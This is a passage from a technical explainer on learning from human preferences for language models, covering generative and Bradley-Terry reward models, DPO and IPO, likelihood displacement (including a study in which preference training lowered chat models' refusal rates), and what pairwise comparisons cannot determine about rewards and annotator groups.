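Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the rejected one. The chosen response gets the higher rating with probability $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.63$ and the lower rating with probability 0.11, and the two ratings are equal with probability 0.26. Training maximizes only the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating, so it discourages equal ratings as well as wrong orders. Unlike a single score, a distribution with two peaks can also represent a response that some people like and others dislike.

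Generative reward models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict or a score. Some directly name the better of two responses, and others rate each response separately. The OPRM study compares several kinds of model, using DeepSeek's published results for the first two rows:

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, preference | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Bradley-Terry, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
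| DeepSeek, written critique and score, 27B | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| OPRM, 32B | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 |

RMB is another benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The study excludes RewardBench from one of its averages because of contamination, and on that average DeepSeek's two models are almost equal, at 64.3 and 64.5. The Bradley-Terry version does better on both parts of PPE, while the critique-writing version does much better on RMB. OPRM has the highest average, 68.5, but it uses a different and larger language model, so its lead cannot all be attributed to the change of likelihood.

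Bradley-Terry models therefore remain competitive where developers need many scores quickly, as in reinforcement learning or in choosing the best of many sampled responses. Choosing among 16 responses takes 16 evaluations if a model scores them one at a time, but 120 if it judges every pair, each with its own written reasoning. According to the OPRM study, generative reward models often struggle to outperform scalar ones when computation is limited. Some systems combine the two approaches by writing a critique and then producing a single score. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace preference data with a program that checks the answer or runs the code. Direct preference optimization also removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

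## Fitting the policy directly, 2023 to the present

The usual procedure first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains a policy to score well under it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) combined these stages in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They used a known formula for the second stage's optimal policy to rewrite the Bradley-Terry likelihood in terms of that policy. This lets developers fit the language model itself to the comparisons, without a reward network or reinforcement learning.

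### From reward to policy and back

For a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Dividing it by $\beta$ does not move the maximum. Writing $r(y)/\beta$ as $\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ then combines the two sums:

$$-\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators are positive, but they do not add up to 1. Let $Z$ be their sum over all responses, and divide by it to get a probability distribution:

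$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the KL divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, and their rewards differ by 0.139, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ favours the better one by $e^{1.39}$, or about 4 to 1, and so gives it 80% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives it only 53% of the time.

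This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ by the policy in training, $\pi$, gives the DPO loss on one comparison:

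$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the usual reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the implicit reward, in place of the network's score. With $g$ for the difference in implicit reward, the gradient is

$$-\beta\,(1 - \sigma(g))\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

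Each gradient step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with the same weight $1 - \sigma(g)$ as in reward model training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are −42 and −38 under the reference policy, and training has moved them to −40 and −39. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-1) = -0.1$, so $g = 0.3$. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 57%, and the loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. The policy is still $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, but DPO's implicit rewards rank the pair correctly because they measure change from the reference policy.

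A predicted win rate of 80% requires $g = \log 4$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million. The two-stage objective requires the same shift if the reward gap is $\log 4$.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than reinforcement learning did, and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

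### When one response always wins

If one response wins every comparison with another, the data violate Ford's condition and the estimated reward gap is infinite. In DPO that gap equals $\beta$ times the shift in log-odds, so the shift must also be infinite, and the loser's probability goes to zero. A larger $\beta$ doesn't help, because an infinite gap divided by any finite $\beta$ is still infinite. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) concluded that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more one-sided, and vanishes when they are unanimous.

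This can happen even when the population's preferences are not unanimous. A response that people prefer 80% of the time wins all of three comparisons with probability 0.51, and in most language model datasets each pair appears only once. According to *Aligning Transformers with Continuous Feedback via Energy Rank Alignment* (2024), the optimal DPO policy then gives the winner probability 1 and the loser 0. That is correct if these are the only two possible responses. If there are others, minimizing the loss only requires the loser's probability to become negligible relative to the winner's, and the winner's own probability can be almost anything.

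Maximum likelihood can also push a reward model toward the same infinite gap, but Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the rewards stay finite because developers regularize the network. The KL penalty can therefore still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early provides some of it.

Their own remedy changes the objective. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both RLHF and DPO maximize a response's average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty, and log-odds have no upper limit. Azar and colleagues maximize the average probability of winning instead, which cannot exceed 1. They call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). Write $h$ for the shift in log-odds from the reference policy:

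$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The IPO loss on one comparison is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

DPO keeps rewarding a larger $h$, while IPO penalizes any $h$ beyond $1/(2\beta)$. If judges compare one pair many times and A wins a fraction $p$, the average IPO loss is smallest at $h = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$:

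| A's win rate | $\beta h$ under DPO | $\beta h$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

If the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability and A always wins, IPO gives A a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. Azar and colleagues also trained policies on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO ended up choosing A every time at every $\beta$ they tried. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the IPO optimum is about 45% for A, 32% for B and 23% for C.

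The squared loss is no longer a Bradley-Terry likelihood, so $\beta h$ no longer estimates the log-odds of winning. IPO also fixes only the ratio between two responses, so each response's own probability can still drift far from the reference policy, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. The finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that at zero IPO loss the rejected response remains the more probable one if the reference policy favoured it by more than a certain factor. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5 and that factor is $e^5 \approx 148$. The probabilities of two long texts can easily differ by more than that. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses and left language models to later work.

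### Both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. If training lowers the probability of the chosen response from 20% to 10% and that of the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one rise fivefold, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.62. The total probability of all other responses grows from 70% to 89%, although the comparisons provide no information about their quality.

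Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement: the loss falls, and so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, the presence of several training examples or of several tokens in each response, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues removed most of these suspects by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They repeated each experiment with ten different prompts and recorded the largest average fall:

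| Model | Preference trained | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability shifted to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The harmful shifts occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing.

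The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the prompt into a vector $h_x$ and holds a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The larger the inner product of the two, the more probable the token. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves $h_x$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Imagine that the vectors have a single coordinate for negativity, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. The direction is then $1 - 2 = -1$. A small step in that direction lowers the inner product for "No" by one unit and for "Never" by two, but raises it for "Yes" by one. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, and "Yes" has gained on both. (Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises "No" directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.)

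For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score. Add up the model's internal vectors over all token positions in each response, and call the sums $H_c$ and $H_r$. The score is

$$H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2.$$

Models were trained on sets of 512 comparisons with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, though at the lowest scores they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

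In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of these prompts, so for over 70% of them both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

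Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first adds the chosen response's ordinary log-probability to the objective, which penalizes a fall in it, and this prevented the drop in refusals. The second keeps only the comparisons with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Keeping 5% of the comparisons raised refusal rates more than the first remedy did, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Filtering therefore discards at least 85% of the data. The third remedy, training on a separate set of human-labeled responses from a variety of models, also avoided displacement. Displacement may be harmless in much ordinary use, as Razin and colleagues accept, since DPO has often improved models' general performance.

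The advice to drop similar pairs seems to conflict with the NormBT correction for reward models, which gives extra weight to pairs with similar representations. The two differ because a reward model can raise one response's score without lowering any other, whereas a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

### Many policies with the same loss

The closed-form solution to the KL-penalized objective is unique, but the DPO loss can have many minimizers. Azar and colleagues gave a three-response example for their own loss, and the same thing happens with DPO. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, $\beta = 1$, and judges compare only A with B, preferring A two times in three. Every policy that makes A twice as probable as B then minimizes the loss. The probabilities of A, B and C could be 50%, 25% and 25%, or 10%, 5% and 85%.

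If C is really as good as B, the KL-penalized objective has one optimum, the first of these policies. Its implicit rewards are 0.41, −0.29 and −0.29, which are the true rewards of 0.69, 0 and 0 minus a constant. The second policy's are −1.20, −1.90 and 0.94. They have the right gap between A and B, but no constant turns them into the true rewards. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, makes this its central objection to DPO. Only one of the minimizers of the DPO loss has implicit rewards that differ from the true rewards only by a constant, so the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum doesn't ensure that training finds it.

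*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) limits the objection by proving that the DPO optimum exists and is unique when both the reference policy and the process that picks responses for comparison give every response a positive probability. In the example, comparing C with either of the others would make the optimum unique. The condition is of little help with language models, because a finite dataset contains almost none of the possible texts. Which minimizer training reaches then depends on the starting point and on how the network's parameters link responses. Displacement is a drift among policies with equal or nearly equal loss.

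A separate reward model cannot determine C's reward either, but it still assigns C a score, and the reinforcement learning stage applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy samples, including C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a theorem to this effect, that training on a fixed set of comparisons requires data covering every response any policy might generate, while online reinforcement learning requires data covering only the responses the best policy generates.

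The ICML paper's alternative is an energy-based model, which assigns each possible output a number, its energy, and makes the output's probability proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$, normalized over all outputs. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a DPO policy already has this form relative to the reference policy, with the implicit reward as the negative of the energy. But the DPO loss uses only two responses at a time, so the normalizing sum cancels, and any information about the other responses is lost. The energy-based model keeps the sum, in effect comparing a response with all others at once, and its maximum likelihood estimate is always unique.

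The sum is too long to compute, so the paper uses an approximate training objective, energy preference alignment (EPA). EPA can train on the same pairs as DPO or on more than two responses per prompt, and the paper reports that it consistently beat DPO on open benchmarks. These results are consistent with the uniqueness argument but don't prove it, because EPA changes the training objective as well as the number of solutions.

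### One stage or two

If the reward model and the policy can both represent anything, DPO and two-stage RLHF lead to the same policy. Azar and colleagues proved that this holds even when the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that the fitted rewards are finite. Real networks have limits, and Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when one or both fall short. They assumed unlimited data from a Bradley-Terry model and judged each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty:

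| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two stages at least as good | Either can win |

The top right-hand result arises because a weak reward model passes its errors on to the policy, while DPO has no separate reward model. When the reward model and the policy fall short in exactly the same way, the two methods tie, and an online version of DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, can outperform both.

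An example from Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, shows what goes wrong when the policy is too limited. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can favour A only at B's expense. Training starts from equal probabilities. At $\beta = 1$, with unlimited and perfectly accurate Bradley-Terry data, the results are:

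| Method | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Separate reward model, then same policy | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO fits the win rate of A over C almost perfectly, but the policy's shape then forces B, the best response, down to 9%, leaving the policy worse than it started. DPO finds the policy whose implied win rates come closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The weighting makes no difference when a perfect fit is possible, but here it isn't, so the choice of pairs determines which response the policy favours. Two-stage RLHF can't reach a perfect fit either, but its compromise maximizes reward.

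The example also shows that the best response can lose probability even when the loss is fully minimized, so the way training proceeds is not the only cause of displacement. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the implicit rewards can fit the data without distorting the policy. They report that it consistently outperformed DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

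Shi and colleagues checked their table with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weakened, and lost when only the reward model was. It also lost when both were weakened, because the reward model had been weakened more. The experiments were small, with three random seeds each, but Shi and colleagues find the same pattern in larger studies by others. They think that even in the original DPO paper, the reinforcement learning that DPO beat relied on a fairly weak reward model.

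With limited data, the two methods differ even if both networks are adequate. A reward model reads a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. For a response of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, the policy's first choice must reflect

$$q(a) = \beta \log \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid a)\, e^{r(a,b)/\beta},$$

which mixes the reward with the reference policy's habits. A reward that depends on only a few features can therefore turn into a target that depends on all of them. In a task built to show this, with $d$ features of which $k$ matter, DPO's squared error in estimating reward gaps falls no faster than $d/n$ after $n$ comparisons, while the error of a separate reward model can fall as $(k \log d)/n$. With 4,096 features of which 5% matter, the second is about 2.4 times smaller, ignoring constants. The reward model's advantage in this proof relies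 on an estimator that limits how many features it may use, which is generally impractical to compute. For the practical estimator the guarantee is weaker, and it does not establish an advantage at the sample sizes for which DPO's limit holds.

Shi and colleagues trained the same network as a separate reward model and with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once for general quality and once for safety. In both cases, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons shrank.

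A larger policy can reduce error from limited capacity, and more comparisons can reduce error from limited data. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish both from a third error, which remains however large the policy or dataset is if no set of scores reproduces people's preferences.

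## What comparisons cannot determine

Even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and developers collect unlimited comparisons, the data do not determine the zero point or unit of a reward model's scores. They also do not link responses that nobody compared, and developers can learn little from them about the mix of people who made the comparisons.

Such ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that would fit unlimited data equally well lead to the same result in that use (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). The same reward model can therefore be safe for one purpose and misleading for another.

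### An arbitrary constant for every prompt

Take any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to the reward, so that $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$. The model's prediction for a comparison depends on the difference

$$r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + f(x) - r(x, y_r) - f(x) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r).$$

If $r'$ differs from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt, every factor of the likelihood is the same under both, so comparisons cannot distinguish them, however much data there is. The classical model has one free constant for each connected set of items, whereas a reward model has one for every prompt, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. Christiano et al. and Stiennon et al. shifted all the scores by a single number, which leaves the differences between prompts arbitrary.

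The KL-penalized objective tolerates this. A policy's probabilities for one prompt add up to 1, so

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[r(x, y) + f(x)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) + f(x).$$

Adding a function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the reward changes the objective by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The addition also doesn't affect which of several responses to one prompt has the highest reward, or the difference between two policies' average rewards on the same prompts.

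Filtering responses by a fixed score threshold is unreliable because comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above 2 as training data for the next model. If one prompt has responses with scores of 5 and 3, and another has responses with scores of 1 and −1, the filter keeps both responses to the first prompt and neither response to the second. Adding 4 to both of the second prompt's scores would fit the comparisons just as well, but both of its responses would then pass. Comparing average rewards on two different sets of prompts is also unreliable, because part of the difference may come from these undetermined levels.

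The offset can also change which response wins when developers train several reward models and use the lowest score, as a precaution against any one model overrating a response:

| | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Reward model 2 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 1 | B |
| Reward model 2, with 4 added | 4 | 5 | B |
| Lower of the two, after the addition | 3 | 1 | A |

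Centring each model's scores on a common reference fixes their offsets, but the choice of reference is arbitrary and can change which response wins. Suppose one model scores B above A by 1, the other scores A above B by 2, and each response gets the lower of its two scores. If both models score B as zero, the lower scores are −1 for A and 0 for B, so B wins. If each model's two scores average zero, the lower scores are −0.5 for A and −1 for B, so A wins. Averaging the two models avoids the problem, since any offset shifts A and B equally, but it gives up the caution of using the lower score.

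### Noise sets the unit of reward

The scores also have no unit of their own. Suppose an annotator of reliability $\kappa$ prefers the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\kappa \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality. Only the product $\kappa\Delta$ appears in the likelihood, so careless judgement of a large difference can produce the same fitted gap as careful judgement of a small one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that annotators' ability and the spread of quality among responses always act together in this way. If true differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\kappa$, annotators pick the better response about 67% of the time. Doubling either the reliability or the spread raises that to 78%.

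The unit matters because the KL penalty has a fixed price. The best policy multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\kappa\Delta/\beta}$, so halving the annotators' reliability has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. With a true difference of 1, $\beta = 0.5$, and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the results are:

| Reliability $\kappa$ | Win rate of the better response | Fitted gap | How often the trained policy gives it |
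|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 73% |

If reliability is the same everywhere, this causes little trouble. Developers choose $\beta$ by trial anyway, and when $\kappa$ is 0.5, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 would restore the middle row's policy. They can also rescale the rewards to a fixed standard deviation.

Neither remedy works when noise differs by topic. If annotators judge code with a reliability of 2 and poetry with a reliability of 0.5, one value of $\beta$ gives the first row's policy for code and the last row's for poetry, although the true differences are equal. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that disagreement can come from a vague task or legitimate differences in taste, so a fitted scale need not measure annotators' errors. A developer who welcomes the difference between the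 policies as caution where the evidence is weak may therefore be mistaking vagueness or taste for weak evidence. The paper also finds that variation in response length can change the fitted scale even when normalized reward differences and preference strength stay the same.

Uneven noise can reverse a ranking. Suppose that people spot rudeness easily ($\kappa = 2$) and factual errors poorly ($\kappa = 0.5$), and that each training pair differs in only one of these qualities. A network that scores responses by a weighted sum of the two will learn to weight politeness four times as heavily as accuracy, even if they matter equally. In that case, a response that is 2 units more accurate and 1 unit less polite is truly better by 1, but the fitted difference is $0.5 \times 2 - 2 \times 1 = -1$.

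Some methods fit a separate scale $s$ for each comparison. Adaptive Preference Scaling, which Hong and others proposed in 2024, divides the gap $g$ by $s$ and multiplies the loss by $s$, giving $-s \log \sigma(g/s)$. This changes how strongly each comparison influences training, but it cannot recover $\kappa$ and $\Delta$ separately, because the choices depend only on their product.

We would learn less about rewards from judges who made no errors. Skalse and colleagues compare data from such judges with data from noisy judges, who err more often when two options are close. The error-free data show only the order of the rewards, while the noisy data also show how large the differences are, provided that the noise level is known.

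### Responses that meet only once

In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the comparison graph consists of thousands of isolated pairs. The only link between these pairs is the reward model's parameters, which are shared across all comparisons.

Sun and colleagues proved that such a model can nevertheless recover the reward. They assume that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into $d$ numbers, that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers, and that training gets close enough to the best possible fit. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the network's predicted probabilities then converge to the true ones, and its reward gaps converge to the true gaps over most of the embedding space. They describe this as convergence to the true reward up to an additive constant.

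The theorem says little about datasets of realistic size. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error bound shrinks like

$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where $s$ grows with the smoothness of the reward and with the rarity of lopsided comparisons. With $s = 2$ and 1,000 embedding dimensions, halving the bound takes $2^{501}$ times as much data. Real rewards may depend on far fewer dimensions, but then the explanation for success lies in the embedding, which the theorem takes as given. The single additive constant also needs comparisons across prompts. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, the guarantee covers gaps of that kind, and each prompt can keep its own offset.

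Sun and colleagues then argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They call this property order consistency. It allows a simpler method, which drops the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a given response won its comparison. The log-odds of winning then serve as the reward. The method works with any standard classifier, including ones built from decision trees, and estimates a response's chance of beating a typical rival.

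The experiments compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, a fine-tuned version of each, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with added noise that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the improvement was measured by the simulated annotator's reward. The classifiers generally did better and lost less as the labels got worse, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Since human labelers often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more, the noisier conditions are probably more relevant.

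These runs support the classifier, but they cannot test the claim about order. Picking the best of 500 responses depends on nothing except order, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes an average. Take three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a reward model that gives them 10, 2 and 0:

| | True reward | Order-preserving reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B and C | 3, 2, 0 | 10, 2, 0 |
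| Best single response | A | A |
| Average for a policy that always gives B | 2 | 2 |
| Average for a policy that gives A or C, half the time each | 1.5 | 5 |
| Probability of A after KL-penalized training ($\beta = 1$, equal start) | 71% | 99.96% |

A policy that could give A every time would do so under either reward. A limited policy may have to choose between a safe style that yields B and a bold style that yields A or C unpredictably, and the bold style scores higher under the distorted reward. The KL penalty creates a similar conflict even for an unlimited policy, because the policy must balance the size of each gain in reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Skalse and colleagues show that in sequential tasks, too, knowing the order perfectly is not enough to find the best policy if actions have uncertain outcomes. Order consistency is therefore enough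 for picking the best of several samples and for unconstrained optimization, but not for the KL-penalized training that most developers use.

Even the order of responses is hard to guarantee from comparisons. Sun and colleagues' lower bound on order consistency applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the noisy annotations. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of their labelers' preferences, and the labelers disagreed with one another too often for any model to reach 85%.

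### Hidden groups of annotators

Datasets often do not record who made each comparison, so the data consist of pairwise win rates averaged over everyone. Very different populations can produce the same averages. In one population, 60% of people give A, B and C strengths of 4 : 2 : 1, and the other 40% have the opposite preferences, 1 : 2 : 4. A second population, in which 20% have strengths of 4 : 2 : 1 and the other 80% are indifferent, produces the same win rates.

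Let $p$ be the probability that someone with strengths of 4 : 2 : 1 prefers the first item of some pair. Someone with the opposite preferences chooses it with probability $1 - p$, and an indifferent person with probability ½. The win rates in the two populations are

$$0.6p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2p \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2p + 0.8 \times \tfrac12 = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

The rates are identical for every pair, and the argument works for any number of items and any scores. They diverge once people choose from all three:

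| | Two opposed camps, 60–40 | 20% with a view, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| B beats C | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| A beats C | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| First choice is A | 40.0% | 38.1% |
| First choice is B | 28.6% | 32.4% |
| First choice is C | 31.4% | 29.5% |

B does worse in the divided population because it is nobody's most likely favourite. The difference is small, so it would take nearly 600 three-way choices to bring the standard error down to half its size.

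Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved what looks like the opposite result. If a population consists of two Bradley-Terry groups, the pairwise rates do determine both groups' scores and sizes, except for a set of cases with measure zero, meaning that scores drawn at random would almost never land on it. The two populations above belong to that set, one because its groups are exact opposites and the other because one group is exactly indifferent. (The result needs at least five items. Five items give ten pairwise rates and nine unknowns, while four items give only six rates and seven unknowns.)

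The exception matters more when the number of groups is unknown. Replacing two people who have opposite preferences with two indifferent people never changes a pairwise rate, so any population that contains some opposed people has the same pairwise rates as another with fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the rates are known exactly, which is far from true when each pair appears only once.

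Richer answers help. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, studied two groups that each follow the Plackett-Luce model over four or more items. They proved that any one of these kinds of data determines both groups:

- everyone's ranked top three out of all the items
- everyone's ranked top two, together with pairwise comparisons
- single choices from menus of two, three and four items
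- complete rankings of sets of four items

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, extended the question to language models, with any number of groups. Each person has a list of weights for features of a response, such as relevance or style, and the reward is the weighted sum. Binary comparisons cannot determine the distribution of weights. If half the population has the weights $v$ and half has $-v$, every comparison splits 50–50 whatever $v$ is. To show that three options are enough, they use a theorem that Jeremy Fox and other economists published in 2012. One choice among three responses from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary freely around zero, that people's weights are unrelated to the responses they see, and that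 very large weights are sufficiently rare. These assumptions make three options enough, whereas Zhao and Xia's list requires more because their items have no features in common.

Many binary comparisons from the same person would also work, as Chidambaram and colleagues show, but the number required grows with the number of features. A realistic reward model would require more comparisons than anyone would answer.

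The EM-DPO algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and training a policy for each group. It estimates membership from how well each group's current policy predicts the annotator's choices. For example, if there are two equally large groups, and their policies give an annotator's choices combined probabilities of 0.50 and 0.06, the annotator belongs to the first group with probability 89%. The algorithm then trains each group's policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that group.

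In one test, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. The table gives the percentage of preferences that the best policy for each personality predicted correctly:

| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
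| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices improved the results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, and slightly worsened them for the third. The results were still far from those with known personalities, so a distribution that unlimited data would determine can still be hard to estimate. A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way one, which may account for part of the gain.

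Even choices from every possible menu do not determine the groups unless a model such as Plackett-Luce restricts them. Suppose half of a population ranks four items in the order A, B, C, D and half ranks them B, A, D, C. In another population, half ranks them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Any menu that includes A or B splits in the same way in both populations, and so does the menu of C and D. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and a single choice per person cannot show this. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proves that nobody can uniquely recover the rankings in a population that contains such pairs, and that such pairs are likely even among randomly drawn rankings.

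### Remedies

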